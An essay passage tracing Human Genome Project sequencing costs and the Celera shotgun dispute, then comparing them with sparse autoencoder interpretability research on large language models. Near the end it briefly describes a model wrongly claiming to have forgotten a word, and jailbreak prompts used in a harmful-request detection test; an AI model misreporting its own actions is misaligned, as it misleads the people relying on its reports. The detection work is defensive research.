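Repeating the same kind of reading does not remove every error. On a gel, neighbouring bands sometimes merge, especially in stretches rich in G and C, and every reading of that strand may then be wrong in the same way. This is one reason laboratories also read the opposite strand.

The 1988 limit remained in use as the standard for draft sequence, which NHGRI describes as covering about 90 per cent of the genome with about 99.9 per cent accuracy. Draft sequence was far cheaper than finished sequence. Reading each nucleotide six times cost about 1.8 cents at March 2003 prices. Sequencing would have easily beaten the committee's forecast if accuracy had been the only requirement, but the committee also wanted long, unbroken sequence, and drafts had many gaps.

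### Why the price fell

Participants have attributed cheaper sequencing to public research money, commercial competition and the experience laboratories gained from large-scale sequencing. All three probably contributed, but the record does not clearly show how much each did.

Public money paid for some of the technology. NIH's genome centres developed three sequencing methods, according to *Unsung Contributors*, and both agencies were funding work on new approaches by 1990. But the programme spent less than its managers wanted. In 1993, Collins and Galas wrote that finishing the human genome by 2005 would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The two agencies' entire genome budget that year was $171 million, about $48 million below the planned level. The genome was still finished two years early, so the managers either overestimated how much research money they needed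 or got help from elsewhere.

Much of the help came from industry. According to a retrospective in Issues in Science and Technology, the sequence would have taken many more years without the capillary machines of Applied Biosystems, which had also sold the first fluorescent gel readers. The retrospective also credits competition from Celera, a private company that bought many of these machines, with speeding up the public project. Competition from Celera cannot explain the fall to 50 cents, because the public project had reached that price before Celera produced its human sequence. It may well explain some of the later fall, but the public centres were also switching to capillary machines and growing rapidly in those years. NHGRI's sequencing budget rose from $23 million in 1996 to about $199 million in 2002.

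Learning from production is easier to test, at least after 2001, because *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives both the price of raw sequence and the cumulative amount sequenced. In many industries, cost falls by a fairly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If learning alone explained the fall in sequencing costs, they should follow the same pattern.

| Period | Growth in total output | Fall in raw price |
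|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to March 2002 | 2.0-fold | 26% |
| March 2002 to March 2003 | 2.3-fold | 23% |
| March 2003 to April 2004 | 2.0-fold | 62% |
| April 2004 to October 2005 | 2.0-fold | 32% |

The price fell in every period, but by very different amounts. Part of the 62 per cent fall may reflect a change in accounting, because NHGRI stopped counting some development costs around 2004. The other periods fit steady learning reasonably well, but they fit steady improvement in machines and chemicals equally well, since either would lower the price as output grew. The count also starts in 2001, so it excludes everything the centres had sequenced before then.

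Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who worked on the sequencing programme at NHGRI, think better machines were the main cause. They also credit the large centres with significant savings from scale, better sample preparation and more economical use of chemicals. This seems the most plausible account, and it partly supports the committee's insistence on pilot projects. A centre had to run a great many readings to learn how to use fewer chemicals on each one. Production sequencing also gave manufacturers a reason to invest, because a machine that runs day and night is worth buying only for a laboratory with enough DNA to fill it. Waiting for sequencing to become cheaper would therefore have removed some of the demand that helped lower its cost.

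### After 2005

Much larger price falls came later, from a different chemistry. The new machines fix millions of short pieces of DNA to a surface and detect each nucleotide as it joins a growing strand, instead of sorting fragments by length. NHGRI's centres switched to these machines in January 2008. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the price of a million raw nucleotides fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15. The price of a whole genome fell only about fivefold, because the new readings were so short that each nucleotide needed 30 of them instead of six. NHGRI kept funding new methods, with about $19 million for ten projects in 2009 and more than $13 million for seven others. Its latest figure, for May 2022, is $525 for a human genome, compared with $95 million in September 2001. That price covers labour, chemicals, machines and overheads, but not assembling or interpreting the sequence. It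 also depends on the first human genome, which laboratories use as a guide for putting the short readings in order.

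## When bulk sequencing began, and whether the maps were needed

The 1990 plan made large-scale human sequencing conditional on a price of 50 cents per finished nucleotide, which laboratories reached in about 1998. By then they had been sequencing human DNA on a growing scale for two years, and a private company had announced that it would sequence the whole genome. Funders started early mainly because existing methods had worked on a smaller genome and nobody could name a better method worth waiting for.

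### Starting with existing methods

In 1993 Collins and Galas still planned to build up sequencing slowly, to a capacity of 50 million nucleotides a year by 1998 for all species together. At that rate, sequencing the human genome alone would take 60 years.

John Sulston and Robert Waterston wanted to go much faster. Sulston directed the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, England, and Waterston ran the genome centre at Washington University in St Louis. Their laboratories were using ordered clones to sequence the genome of a nematode worm, which has about 100 million nucleotides. In September 1994 Waterston suggested using the same methods on human DNA. That December Sulston asked the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to help fund sequencing most of the human genome by 2001, four years ahead of schedule.

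*Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998), a paper from the two laboratories, recalls their public argument in 1995 that existing technology could produce the whole sequence by 2005 with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, the same limit that the National Research Council committee had set. They had not met any cost target, but they expected larger scale, robots and steady small improvements to lower the price as the work went on. They also worried about making the clone maps and about finishing human DNA to the standard they had reached with the worm.

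In October 1995 Olson, who had thought sequencing the genome impossible with the methods of 1987, published an article in *Science* called "A time to sequence". Weber and Myers cited it in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (1997) as a sign that doubts about the value of the full sequence had almost disappeared. The 1988 plan had expected bulk sequencing to start once better technology arrived, but in 1995 people wanted to start partly because no radically new method was in sight. Many geneticists now thought that the existing methods were adequate and that going without the sequence was the greater risk.

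NIH began with pilots in April 1996. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) lists six US centres, with $18 million for the first year and $60 million over three years. The centres were to sequence about 3 per cent of the genome, or 90 million nucleotides, in the first two years. If the pilots succeeded, NIH would scale up and finish by 2005. If NIH spread the remaining $42 million evenly over the next two years, the budget for the first two years was $39 million, or 43 cents a nucleotide, a price that laboratories had not yet reached.

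The laboratories in the international project also agreed to the stricter limit of one error in 10,000 nucleotides, and to leave no gaps. By September 1998 they had finished 190 million nucleotides, about 6 per cent of the genome, and Sulston's and Waterston's groups had done half of that. The two groups had taken on 1.1 billion nucleotides and had sequencing clones in place for about 860 million. They were therefore sequencing some regions while still mapping others, as the 1988 report had allowed.

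### Celera and the new dates

On 10 May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. It would finish four years before the public project's target date (Lambright 2002, *Managing "Big Science"*). Its budget worked out to 10 cents a nucleotide. At the public project's price of about 50 cents, the remaining 2.8 billion nucleotides would have cost $1.4 billion.

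According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the genome project, Celera relied on the new capillary machines of its partner, Applied Biosystems, and on a method that had worked on a bacterium in 1995. That bacterium had 1.8 million nucleotides, so there was little evidence that the method would work on human DNA.

The announcement could have ended the public effort. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalls that a Wellcome Trust official expected its governors to ask why they should put in any more money. The governors roughly doubled their funding instead. In October, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, moved the finish date from 2005 to 2003 and added a draft of 90 per cent of the genome by the end of 2001. By then laboratories had just about met the 50-cent condition of 1990. The new plan's target of 25 cents was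 to be reached during the work and was not a condition for starting it.

Full-scale sequencing began in March 1999, when NHGRI and the Wellcome Trust ended the pilot phase, awarded $81.6 million and moved the target date for the draft up to the spring of 2000. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project Ahead of Schedule* reports that the project's leaders attributed the earlier date to the efficiency and accuracy of the last year of the pilots, while some researchers attributed it to the race with Celera. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reports that Waterston later attributed the acceleration to both better machines and Celera's announcement. The public project and Celera announced their results together at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published separate papers in February 2001.

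### Two ways to sequence a genome

*Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004) reports that Waterston compared assembling the genome to putting a shredded Sunday newspaper back together. In this comparison, the public project separated the sections before shredding them, while Celera shredded the whole paper at once.

In the public project, a laboratory used sequence-tagged sites to pick out BACs from a region, fingerprinted them, and discarded any that did not fit with their neighbours. From the rest, it chose a set that covered the region with little overlap. It then broke each chosen BAC into small random pieces and read enough of them to cover every part six to eight times. A computer joined the readings into two to ten unbroken stretches, called contigs. In the last stage, called finishing, skilled staff closed the gaps, re-read doubtful places and checked the sequence against the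 BAC's restriction fragments.

Celera's method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, leaves out the BACs. A laboratory breaks up the entire genome, reads millions of random pieces, and uses a computer to assemble them all together. Repeats are a bigger problem than with BACs, because a match between two readings has to be unique in the whole genome. The computer has to stop at the edge of any repeat longer than a reading.

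The solution is to read both ends of longer pieces. If a piece is 10,000 nucleotides long and its ends fall in unique sequence on either side of a repeat, the computer can use them to place the two contigs next to each other, in the right orientation and roughly the right distance apart. A set of contigs joined in this way, in order but with gaps between them, is called a scaffold.

The laboratory still has to place the scaffolds on the chromosomes. The readings do not show which chromosome they came from, so the laboratory must find previously mapped landmarks in each scaffold.

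### The exchange of 1997

Weber and Myers had proposed the shotgun method for the human genome a year before Celera existed, and Myers later joined the company. The two wanted to collect 30 billion nucleotides of raw sequence, enough to read each part of the genome ten times, by sequencing both ends of every piece of DNA.

They tested the idea with a simulation that placed pieces and repeats at random along a chromosome of 400 million nucleotides. In each of 100 runs, one scaffold spanned the whole chromosome, because almost every gap between contigs lay inside many pieces whose ends were known. By their figures, reading 30 billion nucleotides, 400 from each end of a piece, takes 37.5 million pieces. If half of these pieces are 10,000 nucleotides long, that half adds up to 62 times the length of the genome. For the whole genome, the simulation left about 16,000 gaps averaging 70 nucleotides.

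Their plan also relied on maps. They pointed out that laboratories had already mapped more than 30,000 landmarks, which would reduce the problem to joining one landmark to the next.

Philip Green of the University of Washington, a co-author of phred, replied in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997) that the simulation had not assembled any sequence. It assumed that the computer would correctly join any two overlapping readings outside a repeat, and it scattered the repeats evenly, whereas real repeats cluster. Some duplicated regions are also hundreds of thousands of nucleotides long and more than 99.9 per cent identical. Green expected the difficulty to grow roughly with the square of the number of repeats, since ten similar copies make 45 pairs that a computer might confuse and 100 copies make 4,950. A BAC usually contains only one copy of a large duplication, so assembling each BAC separately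 avoids the problem. Weber and Myers also wanted DNA from several people, so the computer would have to distinguish differences between people from differences between copies of a repeat.

Green was most worried that a failure would show up too late. A laboratory that finishes one BAC at a time finds bad data within weeks, but a shotgun project would find it only when it tried to assemble everything, after spending most of its money. He did not think a pilot could show whether the shotgun approach would work, because the problems get worse with scale.

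The two sides also disagreed about cost. Weber and Myers put clone-by-clone sequencing at $900 million, assuming an optimistic 30 cents a finished nucleotide. They put their own plan at $390 million, made up of $300 million for raw sequence at 1 cent a nucleotide and $90 million for software and computing. Filling gaps would cost extra. Green answered that mapping and preparing clones took less than 10 per cent of the cost in the most efficient laboratories, while the random readings took 60 to 70 per cent. Going from sevenfold to tenfold coverage would raise the cost of the readings from 70 per cent of the clone-by-clone total to 100 per cent of it, even before any finishing.

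The two estimates assumed different prices for reading a nucleotide. If a finished nucleotide costs 30 cents, and 70 per cent of that pays for reading it seven times, each raw nucleotide costs 3 cents. At that price, the shotgun plan's 30 billion raw nucleotides cost $900 million, and the saving disappears. At 1 cent per raw nucleotide, clone-by-clone sequencing costs about 10 cents a finished nucleotide, or $300 million in total. So most of the saving in Weber and Myers's estimate came from cheaper reading, not from leaving out the clone maps. Weber and Myers argued that large, simple operations would read more cheaply, but big centres working on BACs could buy the same machines.

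Green also thought a shotgun project would do its sequencing too early to benefit from better machines. This turned out to be wrong for Celera, which started with the capillary machines.

### How far Celera relied on public data

Celera produced 27 million readings, enough to cover the genome 5.1 times rather than the ten times Weber and Myers had planned. It made up part of the difference with the public project's sequence, which was free online. Three years later, researchers still disagreed about whether the result counted as an independent genome.

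Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who led three public laboratories, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that Celera's 2001 paper did not show that the genome could be assembled without maps. The paper contained no assembly made from Celera's data alone. Celera had cut the public sequence into artificial readings of 550 nucleotides, each overlapping the next by exactly half, and mixed them with its own. Real readings fall at random and leave gaps, but these left none, so a computer could rejoin them easily. The three scientists tried this with chromosome 22 and recovered very long contigs.

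In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002), Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera that chromosome 22 was a misleading test because its sequence was already finished. Most of the sequence Celera had cut up was still a draft, in unordered pieces of 6,000 to 8,000 nucleotides with errors near their ends. A program that allows for such errors has to accept inexact matches, so it mixes up repeats more often. Myers and colleagues repeated the test under more realistic conditions.

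| Test | Who ran it | Half of the sequence lay in contigs of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22, random readings, fivefold | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 nucleotides |
| Chromosome 22, evenly spaced readings, twofold | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 |
| The same, exact matches required | Myers and colleagues | 2.5 million |
| The same, 6 per cent mismatch allowed | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 |
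| The same, mixed with all other public data | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 |
| All public data | Myers and colleagues | 6,800 |

Celera had the better argument on this point. The public draft had little long-range order that could have survived the cutting. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million nucleotides, compared with 270,000 for the public draft, so most of the long-range order in Celera's sequence must have come from its own paired readings.

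The public leaders were right that the 2001 paper had not tested the shotgun method on its own, and Myers and colleagues accepted that neither of Celera's two assemblies was a completely pure example of it. The public leaders were also right that Celera had relied on the public maps. The first assembly had about 119,000 scaffolds. Those longer than 30,000 nucleotides were few enough for Celera to place using the public landmarks, but they held only 80 per cent of the euchromatin, the loosely packed part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes. For the second assembly, Celera sorted its readings by the public BACs they matched and assembled each region separately. All the biological findings in its paper came from the second assembly.

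Better evidence came in 2004, when Istrail, Sutton and colleagues published an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 without the public clone sequences (*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*). It contained 92.7 per cent of the public reference sequence of 2003, and about 97 per cent of the matching sequence was in the right order and orientation. With the public data added, the same software recovered only 3.4 per cent more of the genome.

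Celera's contigs averaged about 12,700 nucleotides. In the 1997 simulation, the average contig grew from 4,800 nucleotides at fourfold coverage to 17,700 at sixfold, which suggests roughly 11,000 at Celera's coverage. So the simulation predicted contig length quite well, despite Green's objections. But Green was right about large duplications, which made up about half of the 170 million nucleotides missing from the assembly's scaffolds.

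Istrail and colleagues slightly overstated their case when they concluded that Celera's data were enough for a high-quality genome without the public project's data or methods. They also used 104,000 pairs of BAC end sequences, from the kind of work that the Department of Energy had begun funding in 1996. If those BACs averaged 150,000 nucleotides, they covered the genome about five times and supplied the longest links in the assembly. Celera also used public landmark maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes.

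### Which maps were necessary

How much mapping a shotgun project needed depended on how many scaffolds it had to place. Before the human results appeared, Olson predicted more than 100,000 separate pieces, far too many to place with the available landmarks. His prediction was right for the assembly in Celera's 2001 paper, but the assembly of December 2001 had fewer than 5,000 scaffolds, and 330 of them held 99 per cent of the sequence. Better software probably explains most of the change, because the new program ordered the genome about equally well with or without the public clone sequences.

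Those 330 scaffolds averaged about 8.5 million nucleotides. Généthon's 1996 linkage map had a position every 1.6 centimorgans, or very roughly every 1.6 million nucleotides, so an average scaffold would contain about five positions. Two are enough to place a scaffold and orient it. On these figures, the linkage map alone could have placed most of the genome, and the much denser physical map was unnecessary for a draft. But nobody had that software in 1990, or even in 2000, when Celera made its first assembly, so an agency that skipped the physical map would have been betting that someone would develop it.

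Ordered clones were more useful for finishing. Holding quotes Waterston's complaint that Celera had "not completed the experiment", because another laboratory had spent two or three years trying to finish Celera's fruit fly sequence. Powledge reports in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that the fly sequence was by then approaching the official standard, and that the public mouse project had used the shotgun method to make a better draft than the first human one. The mouse project still used BACs to position small contigs and to produce the finished sequence. Waterston and colleagues expected large, complex genomes to need both methods.

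So the linkage map was necessary. Ordered clones were probably necessary for a finished sequence with the methods of the time, but not for a draft. If Green's figures are right, leaving out the clone maps would have saved less than 10 per cent of the cost of sequencing.

### What "complete" came to mean

The public project aimed for a sequence without gaps, but the National Human Genome Research Institute's goals allowed gaps that laboratories could not close, provided they recorded the size and position of each. The project announced in April 2003 that it had finished. The sequence it published in 2004 had 341 gaps and covered about 99 per cent of the euchromatin, according to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*. The project had left out most of the rest of the genome, which consists largely of long, dense repeats, many of them around the middles of the chromosomes.

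In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a human sequence with no gaps. It had about 3.055 billion nucleotides, nearly 200 million of them new, and covered every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a 2024 review, points out that no machine can yet read a human chromosome from end to end, so a computer still had to assemble this sequence from overlapping readings. But the readings were tens of thousands of nucleotides long, and some exceeded 100,000, so they could span repeats that neither method of the 1990s could resolve. The DNA came from a cell line with two nearly identical copies of the genome, which avoided Green's problem of telling variation from repeats. The machines read the DNA directly, without first cloning it in microbes, so stretches that were hard to clone were no longer a problem. About 7 per cent of the genome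 did have to wait for better technology, until almost 20 years after the Human Genome Project was declared finished.

### Would an earlier start have been better?

Sulston proposed in 1994 to sequence most of the genome by 2001. The public project announced a draft covering about 90 per cent of it in June 2000, although full-scale work had begun only in March 1999. The draft was probably more fragmented than the sequence Sulston had in mind, but waiting for capillary machines does not seem to have delayed the project much. Sequencers who started earlier would also have had fewer good clones to work from, because laboratories were still building the large BAC collections in the mid-1990s.

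Starting bulk sequencing earlier would have cost more. At 50 cents a nucleotide, the 2.85 billion nucleotides of the 2004 sequence come to about $1.4 billion, almost $1 billion more than NHGRI's estimate of $450 million for the draft and the finishing. Weber and Myers valued the time saved by its effect on biomedical research, on which Americans were spending about $35 billion a year. If the sequence made that research 1 per cent more efficient, having it a year sooner was worth $350 million. At that rate, an earlier start would have paid for itself only if it brought the sequence forward by nearly three years. Weber and Myers thought 1 per cent was far too low, and at 2 per cent a gain of about 17 months would have been enough.

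The same estimate counts strongly against a later start. Waiting until the end of 2002 to sequence at 9 cents would have saved about $190 million, but the delay of more than three and a half years would have cost over $1.2 billion in lost efficiency.

An earlier start would have cost less than these sums suggest if large-scale sequencing itself lowered the price. But pilots could have provided much of the same experience for far less money. NIH did not launch its large human pilots until 1996, eight years after the National Research Council committee had asked for them, and the project's leaders then credited those pilots with bringing the draft forward. The case for starting the large pilots a few years earlier is stronger than the case for starting bulk sequencing before 1999.

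## Describing a whole language model with sparse autoencoders

In 1995 Sulston and Waterston argued for sequencing the human genome with the methods that had worked on a nematode worm. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly scaled up an existing method in 2024. Researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in very small language models, so both companies built far bigger autoencoders and applied them to models that the public was using. They found millions of features, many of them easy to interpret, but came nowhere near a complete description of the models. Later evidence suggests that even larger autoencoders would not have produced a complete description.

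### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that learns to copy another network's activations under a restriction meant to make the copy easier to interpret. Researchers usually apply it to the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a language model takes as input and adds to.

For each token, the first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, gives every entry in the dictionary a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. Each entry also has a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation itself. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each active entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

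rebuilt activation = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here the *f*s are strengths, the *d*s are directions and *b* is a constant. Nobody chooses what the entries mean. Training sets the encoder and the directions so as to lower a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the report of Anthropic's large run, used

loss = (squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

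averaged over many tokens, with each strength multiplied by the length of its direction. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose λ to set how much it counts. OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a top-*k* rule, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Their main loss is then just the squared error.

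Suppose an activation has three numbers, (2, 2, 2.25), and the dictionary has four entries. The encoder measures how far the activation lies along each entry's direction, and *b* is zero.

| Entry | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 |
| C | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.25 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.4 |

With *k* = 2, only A and B stay active. The rebuilt activation is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4). It differs from the original by 0, 0.2 and −0.15, so the squared error is 0.0625.

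With a penalty of λ = 0.2, the same two strengths give a loss of 0.0625 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.0625. Lowering both strengths by 0.1 raises the squared error to 0.0825 but cuts the penalty to 0.96, so the loss falls to 1.0425. Training with the penalty therefore makes strengths too small. This fault is called shrinkage, and the top-*k* rule avoids it.

Many papers call the entries themselves features, which assumes that each entry corresponds to something the language model really represents. Researchers now dispute this assumption.

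### The large runs of 2024

Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Many entries had clear meanings. One was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held its activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another entry was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. Raising this entry's activity made the model report an error in correct code, so the entry affected the output as well as responding to the input.

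About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live entries. Gao and colleagues largely solved this problem. They trained a 16-million-entry dictionary on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7 per cent of its entries were dead.

Gao and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4 worked when they replaced the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones. The usual measure compares the result with setting all the activations to zero, and by that measure the dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of performance. But zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor copy scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the rebuilt activations. It was about 10 per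 cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4. By that standard, the dictionary left out a good deal of what the model was using.

Anthropic had more direct evidence of missing entries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name many streets, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. As a rough rule, a dictionary with *N* live entries had an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in *N* tokens. Other entries can sometimes supply the information when a concept lacks its own, since "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

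### What a full set would cost

By the same rule, a dictionary that gave an entry to a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live entries, 83 times as many as Anthropic's largest. The computing needed for training grows in proportion to the number of entries times the amount of data. If each entry needs a fixed number of examples, the data must also grow 83-fold, and the computing grows by a factor of 83², or about 7,000. Gao and colleagues found that data needs grew more slowly on GPT-4, as the 0.65 power of dictionary size. That would reduce the factor to about 1,500, but they expected this trend to break down eventually. Both factors are for a single layer.

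Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They wrote that finding a full set for all layers would take much more computing than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field had to find much more efficient algorithms.

This resembles the 1988 argument for delay. In both cases, people who knew the existing method well judged that finishing the job with it would take too many resources, and asked for a better one. But the $3 billion estimate of 1988 was an optimistic price per nucleotide multiplied by a number of nucleotides that was already known to be about right.

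Anthropic's researchers could not make such a calculation because they had no estimate of how many features the model contained and no way to tell when they had found them all. They also doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. The National Research Council committee could plan for a 25-fold improvement because it knew how much DNA there was to read, but nobody can work out the equivalent figure for a language model.

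The human genome also stayed the same size while sequencing improved, whereas language models keep growing. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error, so growth in model size will offset some of any improvement in efficiency.

### Larger dictionaries do not just add entries

A larger dictionary can split an entry from a smaller one into several more specific entries, which researchers call feature splitting. Anthropic's 1-million-entry dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven. In sequencing, reading a second stretch of DNA did not change the first. If larger dictionaries likewise kept the old entries and only added new ones, cost would still be the main obstacle.

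In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries were approaching a final list of units. They called a set of units canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (none of its units could be broken into smaller ones). They mainly studied eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small OpenAI model.

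Researchers took single entries from a larger dictionary and added them to a smaller one. If the rebuilt activations improved, the entry held information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If they got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now included twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted entries by how closely their directions matched, after checking that this predicted the effect fairly well. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

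So small dictionaries are incomplete, and making them larger does help. But the gains shrink:

| Entries | Squared error | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.22 | |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 27% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 18% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 14% |

The error may never reach zero. Gao and colleagues fitted their GPT-4 results much better when they assumed that some error would remain at any dictionary size. With 128 entries active at a time, their formula gives an error of about 23 per cent of the variance for a dictionary of 16 million entries and about 18 per cent for an unlimited one. They suggested that the remaining error might be noise, which would do little harm, or some structure that a list of directions cannot capture.

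A more serious problem is that the loss can favour the wrong entries. Suppose that A in the numerical example stands for "blue" and B for "square", and that the language model represents colour and shape separately. A dictionary with spare entries could use one for "blue square", pointing along 2A + 3B. That entry alone would rebuild the same activation with a strength of √13, or about 3.6, whereas the strengths of A and B add up to 5. The squared error is the same, the penalty is lower, and one entry is active instead of two. Leask and colleagues point out that with three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may learn the nine combinations instead of the six basic properties that a small one would learn.

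Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary has a separate entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry at a time, but it would explain nothing.

To see whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the directions in the 49,152-entry dictionary. It used about four of its entries to rebuild each direction. For example, it rebuilt the entry for Albert Einstein from a mixture that included entries for scientists, Germany and famous people. They tested these breakdowns by giving a language model descriptions of the parts and having it pick the original entry from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

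This is good but limited evidence that many entries in large dictionaries are not atomic. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. A network might also use "Einstein" as a single unit and still store it close to "scientist" and "Germany". The researchers studied only two small models, with dictionaries far smaller than Anthropic's. They did not rule out canonical units, and they advised looking for them with other methods and choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

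### Different dictionaries from the same data

The 1988 committee wanted an independent unit to re-sequence samples of each laboratory's work, because it assumed that two correct readings of the same DNA would agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a similar check on dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random numbers that training starts from.

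Entries come in no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs them one to one to maximise their average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its members matched closely in both the encoder and the decoder. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30 per cent of their entries. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42 per cent. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

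The unmatched entries were harder to interpret on average, but some had very clear meanings, such as abbreviated place names in legal citations. A single run therefore misses some interpretable entries that another run would find. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, although they should overlap more if they were converging on one correct list.

The instability depends partly on the method. Longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than those trained with the top-*k* rule, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had reported over 90 per cent agreement. Researchers could perhaps improve stability by going back to the penalty, but they would lose some accuracy. The stable entries could also still be the wrong ones, because the penalty favours "blue square" in every run.

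No amount of training would remove all the ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest case. If two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to rebuild the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

A dictionary can be useful without being unique or complete. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users.

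The team compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. One was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with weights learned from labelled examples. The other used only a few dictionary entries. The researchers expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, but they thought a detector built from a few meaningful entries might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

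They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. The best single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

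Another comparison showed that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the score fell by only 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the new prompts. An autoencoder can apparently rebuild activations well enough for prompts like those in training and still lose information needed for new ones.

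The researchers were unsure why the entries failed. The dictionary might have lacked the right concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. Or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly on this task. They guessed that there were several causes, and they would not have changed direction because of this result alone. But other groups were also reporting failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni's group recalled that promising early results kept disappearing when compared with a strong enough method.

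DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much into them, though it did not call them useless.

### Replies and the method in 2026

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reasonably reply that DeepMind tested them on the wrong task. Anyone with thousands of labelled examples of a concept can train a probe for it, so a dictionary should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, who argue in its title that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

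Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. Among the active entries, they unexpectedly found one for internal conflict. When they increased its activation, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it. They also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find entries, but in most cases the probes failed to change the model's behaviour as intended.

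DeepMind's team also benefited from this kind of discovery. One dictionary entry separated harmful prompts from harmless ones because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. That also helped the linear probe, which slightly biased the comparison against the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover such problems too, so it is unclear how much the team needed the dictionary.

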